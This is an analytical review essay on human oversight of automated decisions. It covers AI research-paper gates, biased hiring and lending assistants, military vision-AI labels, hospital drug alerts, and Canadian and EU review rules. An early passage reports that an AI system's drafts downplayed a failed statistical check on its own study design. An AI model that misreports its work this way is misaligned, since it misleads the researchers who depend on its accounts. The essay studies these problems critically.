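
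In the main experiment, 72 of 100 papers produced without these safeguards had a critical failure, compared with 16 of 100 produced with them. The safer version had gates and also processed the data with fixed, tested code instead of code the model wrote for itself, so the gates may not explain the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately in a further 80 runs. Adding gates reduced failures from 7 in 20 to 4 in 20 when the system used fixed code, and from 14 in 20 to 9 in 20 when it didn't. With so few runs, these reductions could be due to chance.

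The scoring also favours the gates, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed paper. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of circulation, but a researcher who refused everything would have a perfect score. With the safeguards, the proportion of runs without a credible method roughly halved, from 69% to 35%, while the headline failure rate fell by more than three-quarters. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much sound work the gates stopped, which in this experiment would be the equivalent of rejecting correct advice.

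In one of their examples, the system proposed to study whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. This comparison makes sense only if the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand, and a statistical check showed clearly that they hadn't. The AI's early drafts played this down. The human researcher eventually refused publication at the third gate, after the results were in. The case supports giving a person the power to refuse, but it provides no evidence for asking her to decide before she sees the results.

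Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide her effort between a gate and general supervision of the project. The best share for the gate, λ*, is

*λ\* = ln(χ·n·ψ_A / ψ_Z) / ψ_A*

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces, and *χ* describes how tightly their quality clusters. *ψ_A* and *ψ_Z* are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general supervision. With invented values of *χ* = 2, *ψ_A* = 3 and *ψ_Z* = 1.5, the gate should get 46% of her effort if there is one candidate and 83% if there are three. If *χ·n·ψ_A* is no greater than *ψ_Z*, she should not use the gate at all. The experiment did not estimate any of these quantities, so reviewers cannot use the formula to plan their time.

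The model also implies that safeguards help most with material unlike the AI's training data. The results fit this, since failures fell most, from 88% to 16%, on an obscure set of Qing-dynasty population registers. But that comparison again includes the change of code.

Every paper went through the gates, and Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the researchers spent at them, what they looked at, or whether two researchers would have made the same decision. The gates may have made people less deferential to the AI, or they may have worked only because they let people stop methods they could already recognize as bad.

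## Experiments in which the error is a moral one

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answer, but moral errors often can't be checked against a known answer. If a bank's software recommends lending to Marco rather than Anna, and both look like decent borrowers, nobody can prove that choosing Marco was wrong. If the bank prefers men to equally qualified women in thousands of such pairs, it is discriminating, but a reviewer at an ethical checkpoint sees one file at a time, and no single file shows the discrimination.

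### Hiring and lending with a biased assistant

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment on whether professionals correct this sort of bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. To simulate a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to return to the lender.

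The researchers then trained two kinds of prediction program on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair program and 477 had the generic one. Those with the generic program read beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

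The professionals did not follow either program much. Even when a program graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic, discriminatory one. Yet the programs changed who was chosen overall, since a slight influence in one direction can shift the average of more than 5,000 choices even if it rarely decides a particular one. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair program, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic program, they discriminated against women and Italians.

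The centre's policy unit, the EU Policy Lab, has summarised the experiment twice. *Fair decision making* (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they followed biased advice as readily as fair advice. Both are true, but a reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that the biased program was harmless.

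Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the program. This was also true of the discriminatory program, whose advice was good by the standard that determined participants' pay but bad by the standard of equal treatment. Whether a professional who rejected that advice relied on it too little therefore depends on the standard applied. Planted factual errors, such as advice to treat the wrong engine, don't raise this problem because nobody benefits from following them.

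The warning about discrimination is the closest thing here to a checkpoint's moral message. It appears to have had no effect, but people might have followed the generic program more without it, and no group used the program that way. The warning also came only once, at the start, and was about the program in general rather than a particular choice. The bias was also easier to see than it is likely to be in real lending software, because the screen graded each characteristic separately and might show two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female".

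Professionals who said they preferred a certain type of applicant also tended to choose that type, and this tendency was equally strong with the fair program, the generic one or no program. So the fair program neither helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had worried about, nor restrained them.

### The employer's point of view

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, whose answers suggest why someone might follow advice after reading that it could be discriminatory. The volunteers distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society. They saw their job as representing the employer, were not willing to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got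 no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that overseers often conform to an AI's bias when it fits their organisation's norms. That is plausible, but a sample of 13 volunteers is too small to show how common it is, and the experiment had no employer whose norms they could follow. The interviews are better evidence about the volunteers' working lives than about their 12 choices in the experiment.

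These experiments point to a weakness in a checkpoint that relies on the reviewer's conscience. If the benefits agency holds a stop order because a family would lose a fifth of its income, the reviewer may already know that this is bad for the family, but she doesn't know whether her manager will accept that as a reason to override. A written rule on when she may do so could help her more than a vivid description of the harm.

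### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer can be properly sceptical of software in general and still defer to it about certain people. Madalina Busuioc and Saar Alon-Barkat use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches their existing beliefs and stereotypes. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* builds on an earlier survey experiment in which they found this pattern among Dutch participants.

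In one study, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which the researchers took as a lack of automation bias. This is a narrow test, because people who often followed bad predictions from both sources would also show no difference. The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

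Officials may behave differently. When the same researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suspect that a recent childcare benefits scandal involving a discriminatory algorithm had made the officials more alert to the problem. If so, the effect might return as the scandal fades from memory, but nobody has shown this.

In the benefits agency, selective adherence might mean that a caseworker opens the payroll record for most claimants but not for a mother with a Romanian name, because "moved abroad" seems likely. The caseworker's overall override rate would look normal. To find the problem, the agency would have to compare how often she confirms wrong stop orders for different groups of claimants. A moral threshold based on income wouldn't flag these files, and a pause might not stop her from relying on the stereotype.

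### A rifle or a camera

Shooting an unarmed person is a moral error that researchers can score objectively, because rules of engagement set out when a soldier may fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested such decisions in 2024 with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, examined "vision AI", software that detects and labels people and objects on a screen.

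Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. The trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and eventually produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Trainees fired by clicking the mouse, and their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers put correct mock AI labels on some clips and incorrect ones on others, and left the rest unlabelled.

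In the first round, 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The labels still made no significant difference. The shares of correct decisions were as follows:

| | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
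| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The researchers present these figures as results for the clips with the rifle and camera alone. They average out to the totals for all the clips, though, so they probably cover everything.)

With blurred footage, the trainees did best when the label was wrong, which is almost certainly chance. The best and worst columns in that row differ by about six decisions out of 108. A sample this small can rule out an effect as large as the one in the mammogram experiment, but it could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to the people in the footage.

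The trainees seem to have fired too readily, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that they hesitated. The researchers base this on accuracy in the clear footage, which was 96.1% for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting. Those percentages fit the overall accuracy of 77.6% only if 96.1% is the share of decisions *not to shoot* that were right. On that reading, the trainees fired in about 68% of the clips, although only half called for it, and shot roughly four in ten of the people holding a camera or a phone. In the blurred footage, they shot about half of those people.

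Most of these mistakes involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. According to the researchers' model, when someone in military clothing held a camera instead of a rifle, and the label was wrong, the chance of a correct decision in clear footage fell from 94% to 32%. The trainees were usually confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong. So the worst moral errors in the experiment mostly came from people trusting what they thought they saw. Waiting to shoot until a second person had checked the object might have prevented some of these errors, but this would have left colleagues exposed when the object was a rifle.

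The null result may not extend to harder cases, because the clips had wrong labels about as often as right ones, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Ignoring labels that unreliable is sensible. The researchers suggest that future studies use an AI that is right 80% of the time, so that people have a reason to trust it and could come to trust it too much.

The labels also described things the trainees could see for themselves. Each clip showed one obvious suspect, and some trainees found the pace too slow to feel urgent. An officer approving a target that software has picked out of surveillance data may have nothing comparable to look at. The difficulty of the task may matter, since trainees more often said that the labels had affected their decisions, for better or worse, when the footage was blurred. The measured results don't show such an effect,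 but the second round was too small to rule it out.

### Feeling responsible

No trainee believed that anybody would die, so the experiment could not test one reason people might rely on AI in war, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call "moral buffering". Someone who uses her own judgement and kills the wrong person may find the guilt hard to bear. If she followed a machine's recommendation, she can share the responsibility with whoever decided to use the machine. She may therefore prefer to defer to the machine even when she does not particularly trust its accuracy. The researchers propose to test this by telling participants more about the stakes and seeing whether the participants shift the blame onto the AI.

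People's sense of responsibility isn't always self-serving. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality, then rated how responsible they were for the results. Their ratings closely followed a mathematical model of how much they should have contributed, which was little when the system was much better than they were. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had an excellent system, who relied on it too little and took on too much responsibility.

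These classifications hurt nobody, so the ratings probably reflect influence over the result more than guilt. Still, the exception suggests that a checkpoint message such as "this family's rent depends on you" might make a reviewer feel more responsible without making her better at recognising a wrong stop order. She could then start rejecting sound advice, much as the poor classifiers did.

Making people answer for their work is another way to strengthen their sense of responsibility. Skitka's group reduced students' errors by making them accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. In later analyses, however, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects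 of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also examined whether people perceived themselves as accountable.

Perhaps feeling accountable makes pilots check, or perhaps careful pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable. If the second explanation is right, recording the reviewer's name at a checkpoint will not make a careless reviewer careful. The pilots may also have felt responsible before the experiment began, in which case the researchers' instructions would have added little.

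Moral errors add a further complication, because the reviewer and her agency may want different things. An airline and its pilots both want the plane to land safely, but an agency may want to save money while its reviewer worries about a family. Judging by the interviews with hiring and banking staff, making her answer to her manager could make her more likely to confirm the stop. If she had to explain herself to an appeals officer or to the mother, she might check the payroll record more carefully. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat have designed an experiment closer to this problem than the aviation studies. It makes randomly chosen participants accountable before they decide, to test whether this reduces selective adherence.

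### The missing comparison

None of the experiments so far has tested a checkpoint that holds only the decisions that cross a moral threshold and tells the reviewer why. The meal experiment included a pause but gave no moral reason for it, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment used a moral warning with no pause. To learn what an ethical checkpoint adds, researchers would need to vary the pause and the moral warning separately in one experiment.

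The benefits agency could do this with three groups of reviewers and the same set of files. In each file, the software recommends stopping a payment, and the evidence that confirms or contradicts it is two clicks away. The groups differ only in what happens when the order would take more than a tenth of a family's income:

| Group | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|
| No pause | The reviewer can confirm the order with one click |
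| Neutral pause | The order waits for two minutes with the message "Please wait before continuing" |
| Moral pause | The order waits for two minutes with a message such as "This would take 18% of the income of a household with two children" |

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the interruption, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of the moral reason. Without the neutral pause, the agency might credit its ethical message with an improvement that any two-minute wait would have produced. The moral message has to appear on both sound and unsound orders, with equally large losses in both, because otherwise reviewers could learn to treat the size of the loss as evidence that the software is wrong.

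The researchers should assign each reviewer to one group. If they assigned files instead, the same person would see all three versions, and what she learned from the moral messages would affect how she handled the other files. They should also include wrong orders below the threshold, and others above it that the trigger misses because the income figure is out of date. These would show whether reviewers in the two groups with pauses become careless about files that go through without one.

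For factual errors, the results would give each group's d′ and criterion, and the software could record which reviewers opened the payroll record. Where no answer key exists, the researchers could use matched files. Half of each group would see a claimant with a British name, and the other half would see the same facts with a Romanian name. The name shouldn't change the decision, even if reasonable people might disagree about whether the agency should stop the payment. If it does, the researchers have measured a moral error without having to decide who is right. The reviewers could also justify each decision in a sentence and rate how responsible they felt.

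The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of wrong recommendations without a pause and 50% with a neutral pause. Each group then needs about 390 independent judgements of wrong recommendations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each reviewer judges eight wrong recommendations, that means about 49 reviewers per group. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, and a modest correlation of 0.1 multiplies the number of reviewers needed by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 83 per group.

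Detecting the effect of the moral reason could take many more reviewers. If it lowered acceptance by only another five points, from 50% to 45%, each group would need about 330 reviewers, or roughly 1,000 altogether. The Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals, so a sample of that size is feasible. Keeping them for several weeks would be harder and more expensive, but a single session can't show whether reviewers still read the moral message after they have seen it two hundred times.

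## Interruptive drug alerts in hospitals

Since at least 2000, hospitals have used software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions, and their records cover millions of warnings. A drug alert works much like an ethical checkpoint. The hospital decides in advance which risks are serious enough to trigger a warning, the software checks each order for them, and a clinician often has to respond before a risky order goes through. The parallel is only partial, because the threshold concerns medical harm to one patient rather than fairness or rights, and the software usually interrupts the clinician's own decision rather than an automated one.

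### From rule to response

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Together, the two drugs make bleeding much more likely. The hospital's ordering software has a rule that lists this pair, so when the doctor enters the antibiotic, the software finds warfarin among the patient's current drugs and displays a message. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes a system in which the doctor can then proceed, change the order, cancel it or order a laboratory test.

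*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) calls an alert passive if it appears on the screen but needs no response, and interruptive if the clinician has to respond before continuing. Often the clinician has to give a reason for continuing. A hard stop blocks the order completely. Some hospitals use something between an interruptive alert and a hard stop. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors need a password to override certain warnings, according to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015).

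In the benefits agency, the reviewer prevents a harmful decision by overriding the software's recommendation. A doctor who overrides a drug alert lets her own order go ahead despite the warning. If the warning was correct, she has relied on the software too little. If she obeys a false warning, she makes a commission error by withholding a drug that the patient needs.

### Why clinicians override most alerts

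Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked a sample of overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines. Their verdicts varied enormously:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
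|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

One study in the review found only 12% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate, so these ranges are too narrow. Assessors within each study usually agreed with one another, but each study used its own criteria. A hospital can't assume from another hospital's results that its own overrides are mostly appropriate.

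The most common reasons for overriding alerts included "will monitor" and the patient having tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but a plan to monitor protects the patient only if someone carries it out. A hospital therefore has to check what happened afterwards to know whether an override was justified.

The largest log comes from two Saudi hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4,446,730 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 95%. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered. The log contains no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. The researchers assessed only 307 alerts for appropriateness, about one in 14,500, so the study is much better evidence of how often clinicians override alerts than of how often they are right to. Among the assessed alerts, clinicians most often wrongly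 overrode allergy warnings. Poly and colleagues had suggested revising allergy alerts first because so many of those overrides were appropriate. A hospital that followed this advice without checking its own records could turn off the warnings its doctors most need.

Many overrides are correct because the alert was unimportant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a review of 382 alerts, only 28 of which were clinically relevant. Overriding the other 354 would have been correct. But the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

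Data from intensive care give a better idea of how many important warnings clinicians miss. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. If both figures describe the same alerts, clinicians wrongly override about 14 of every 100 alerts and accept 10. Even if all 10 acceptances are right, they heed only about 41% of the warnings they should.

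Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts after many false alarms, and then dismiss the true ones too. But a high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue, since clinicians were right to dismiss so many of the warnings.

Some alerts are badly designed, which more conscientious clinicians would not fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning about suicidal thoughts that relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Another alert, meant for staff admitting patients to hospital, also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

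### Blocking the order

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger interruption, which the university's health system, Penn Medicine, calls a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to confirm that the patient needed both.

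The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the alert as a pop-up window with a message that the order could not be processed because of a significant potential interaction. Clinicians could get past the alert by recording that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist.

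The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The results were as follows:

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered the drug | 83 | 128 |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were about 88% lower with the nearly hard stop (95% confidence interval 67% to 96%).

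The hospital's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial in February 2007, because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had to wait for drugs they needed promptly, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. It agreed only on condition that somebody monitored the patients.

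Compared with usual practice, the alert stopped about 85 more orders out of 194, and the researchers found four delays, or roughly one for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented. The published results cover prescribing rather than bleeding, and 342 alerts would be far too few to detect a difference in such uncommon events.

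The term "desired" is also accurate only if stopping was right. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as Penn Medicine notes. Some of the 111 desired responses may therefore have been commission errors, in which a clinician gave up a necessary drug because of the alert. Not all the delays were errors of this kind, however. Bell and colleagues quote the trial's report of "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation", which suggests that some patients went without the drug because the order failed, not because a clinician decided to withhold it.

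A patient goes without an antibiotic while the order is on hold, whereas the Belfast mother keeps her payments during a hold. Clinicians therefore need a quick way past a checkpoint for urgent treatment, but this alert was effective partly because it was inconvenient to get past.

A separate trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested a milder alert about warfarin and a common class of painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it, while the comparison group saw a commercial passive alert. The alert that required a response did no better (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This trial and the one that blocked orders involved different drugs, so the comparison is rough, but it seems that requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning changes little and blocking the order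 changes a lot. A block can change what happens without anybody thinking harder, so this is awkward for anyone who hopes that checkpoints work by making people think.

### When the alert is wrong or missing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested whether checking software also makes clinicians worse at spotting errors themselves. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed from a list of drugs for nine invented cases. One drug in each case was dangerous for that patient, and a pharmacist rated most of these prescribing errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

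In three of the cases, the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The remaining three had no alerts. A standard drug reference was always available on screen. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
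|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal. But when the software missed a danger, students missed it far more often than they did unaided. When the software wrongly flagged a safe drug, they withheld it nearly two-thirds of the time. This is direct evidence that an automated check can cause both kinds of automation bias error. Like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, the students had the contradicting evidence in front of them.

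The effect of a missing alert is a little harder to isolate. Whenever the software missed the dangerous drug, it also flagged a safe one, so a student might have stopped looking because she thought she had found the problem, not because she took the lack of an alert to mean the drug was safe. Either way, the patient would receive the dangerous drug. In the cases without alerts, the researchers also told students that nothing was checking their work and advised them to use the reference, which may have made them more careful.

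Failing to look does not seem to explain all of the students' errors. In some cases, the researchers interrupted students with a dose calculation, which appeared only when they opened the drug reference. With wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students triggered this interruption, compared with 84 when there were no alerts. Yet 69 of the 116 still withheld the safe drug. They may have read the entry for a different drug, but some probably read the right one and followed the alert anyway. The interruption made no significant difference to their errors, which is a reason to doubt that breaking a reviewer's routine is enough to make them more careful.

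The students caught about 92% of the errors that the software flagged, 22% of those it missed and 51% of those in cases without alerts. If these rates held generally, alerts would reduce the number of missed errors only if they flagged more than about 41% of dangerous orders. Most good systems could presumably do that for the dangers they cover. But the students had not spent years dismissing alerts. If clinicians corrected only 41% of flagged errors, as the intensive care figures suggest, they would catch fewer errors than the students did without alerts, even if the system flagged every dangerous order.

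That comparison is deliberately harsh. The experiment tested students rather than experienced clinicians, and nobody knows how many of those intensive care errors clinicians would have caught without alerts. Every case in the experiment also contained a dangerous drug, whereas few real cases do. Outside the laboratory, the evidence for over-reliance is mostly self-reports from prescribers. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* mentioned the potential for over-reliance on ordering systems and complained that excessive alerts distracted them.

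More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but Lyell and colleagues note that it also tends to increase automation bias. They also report little success so far from training people about automation bias, prompting them to verify, or exposing them to the software's failures.

### Fewer alerts and better ones

If irrelevant warnings teach clinicians to ignore important ones, removing them should make prescribing safer. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The units switched at different times, in a random order, to a system that showed warnings only for drug interactions that mattered in intensive care. The researchers could then compare each unit with itself before the switch and with units that had not yet switched.

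The trial included 9,887 patients. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that clinicians gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations with the tailored alerts. When they did give one, they more often monitored the patient properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Ameen Abu-Hanna, one of the researchers, said in Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* that hospitals need "fewer and more relevant alerts".

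This is probably the best evidence that too many interruptions reduce safety, because the improvement came from showing clinicians fewer alerts. It doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause, since nobody measured the clinicians' attention. The 12% to 14% reduction also left most of the dangerous drug combinations in place, although some of them would have been medically necessary.

Another remedy is to sort alerts into tiers, with a passive notice for minor risks, an interruption for moderate ones and a hard stop only for the most severe. An ethical checkpoint uses a moral threshold in a similar way. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's review *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found only low-certainty evidence, from a single study, that prioritised alerts prevent more harm than unprioritised ones. Clinicians may also not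 change an order just because the risk is severe. Strom considered the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole one of the very few known to matter, yet under usual practice clinicians reordered the drug 86% of the time.

A third approach is to fit the alert to the patient. Some people carry versions of the CYP2C9 gene that slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts that appeared only for such patients. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, a much higher rate than in most alert logs. The rate hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, so there was no obvious sign of alert fatigue.

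The clinicians were also selective. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before, and the published counts imply that they accepted about 96% otherwise. Such a difference would be unlikely if they were clicking without thinking. It is less clear whether they were right, because a patient who has tolerated a painkiller so far still has the same gene. The study also had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have chosen another drug even without the alert.

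Tailoring alerts depends on accurate patient information, which can be out of date, as the benefits agency's income figures were. Still, the US review found that alerts were more often relevant when they used patient-level data. It also found that improved alert systems reduced the odds of medication errors by about 15% compared with standard ones (95% confidence interval 3% to 26%), although that estimate comes from only two studies.

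### What an alert log leaves out

An alert log can show how many interruptions each rule produces, how often each ward overrides alerts, and whether clinicians give a reason. With a careful review of patients' charts, it can also show which overrides were mistakes. But it can't show what a clinician would have done without the alert. If she cancels an order after a warning, the log records a success, even if she had already noticed the problem. A hospital could estimate this by recording some alerts without displaying them and counting how many of those orders clinicians changed anyway, provided that it was safe to withhold the warning.

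Randomised trials provide that comparison, and their results are less favourable. Bell and colleagues found a benefit to prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of 56 studies with weaker designs, such as comparing a hospital before and after it introduced alerts. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Most of the randomised trials had weaknesses too, and only three reported what happened to patients. Two of those three found a benefit, and the third was Strom's trial of the nearly hard stop.

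The US review could not estimate the net benefit of alerts because evidence on benefits and harms mostly came from different studies. It found moderate-certainty evidence that ordering systems with alerts reduce medication errors. But one estimate behind that finding, a comparison with paper prescribing, has a confidence interval from a 69% reduction in the odds of an error to a 79% increase.

Omission errors are the hardest to find because the alert log omits dangerous orders that raised no alert. A pharmacist could look for them in a random sample of the orders that raised no alert. But the same review cites an estimate that only about 0.1% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain a clinically important error, so she might have to read several thousand to find a handful.

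## Human review in public agencies and the laws that require it

Hospitals largely decide for themselves which alerts to install, but public agencies have less choice because the law increasingly requires a person to take part in automated decisions. In Canada, this requirement depends on the risk of the whole system, while under EU data protection law it depends on the decision's effect on an individual.

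### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in force since 2019 and binds most federal institutions. It covers software that helps an official decide as well as software that decides alone, so an agency can't avoid it by calling its software advisory. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the directive may even cover AI agents that carry out transactions.

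The directive divides systems into four levels by their likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests. Level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects, and Level IV decisions have permanent ones. Under the 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include "specific human intervention points", and a human must make the final decision.

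This rule resembles an ethical checkpoint, since a threshold based on harm and reversibility determines when a person must be involved. But the threshold is set for a whole project rather than for each case. If the Belfast agency were Canadian and its matching software at Level II, the software could stop the mother's payments without anybody opening her file. At Level III, a caseworker would have to make the final decision on every stop order, including one that costs a well-off couple a few dollars a month. The caseworker would have no guidance from the rule on which files deserve more time.

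Agencies determine their level using the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions and a maximum risk score of 169. Level III begins at 51% of the maximum. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes the assessment as mainly an advance check, though agencies must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change.

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as data quality, audit trails and appeals. An agency that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the matching software scores 95 points, or 56%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, so the agency no longer needs a person to make the final decision. A good appeals process is worth having, but the mother can use it only after the agency has decided against her. The deduction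 removes the requirement for a human decision only for systems that start between 51% and about 59%, but the rule matters most in these borderline cases.

An agency that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If it doesn't know how long the harm might last, for example, the system gets the lowest risk score on that question.

The Secretariat proposed clearer duties for reviewers in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). At the two higher impact levels, people would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and could override it. Agencies would also have to record overrides and use them to find and correct problems. The government has evidently revised the directive since 2023, because the section numbers in the assessment tool's May 2026 instructions match neither the 2023 text nor the proposal.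 Those instructions still tie the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

Recording overrides can help an agency find faults in its software, but these records don't include stop orders that reviewers wrongly confirm.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness may not prevent this, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training.

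The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with photographs of wanted people. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

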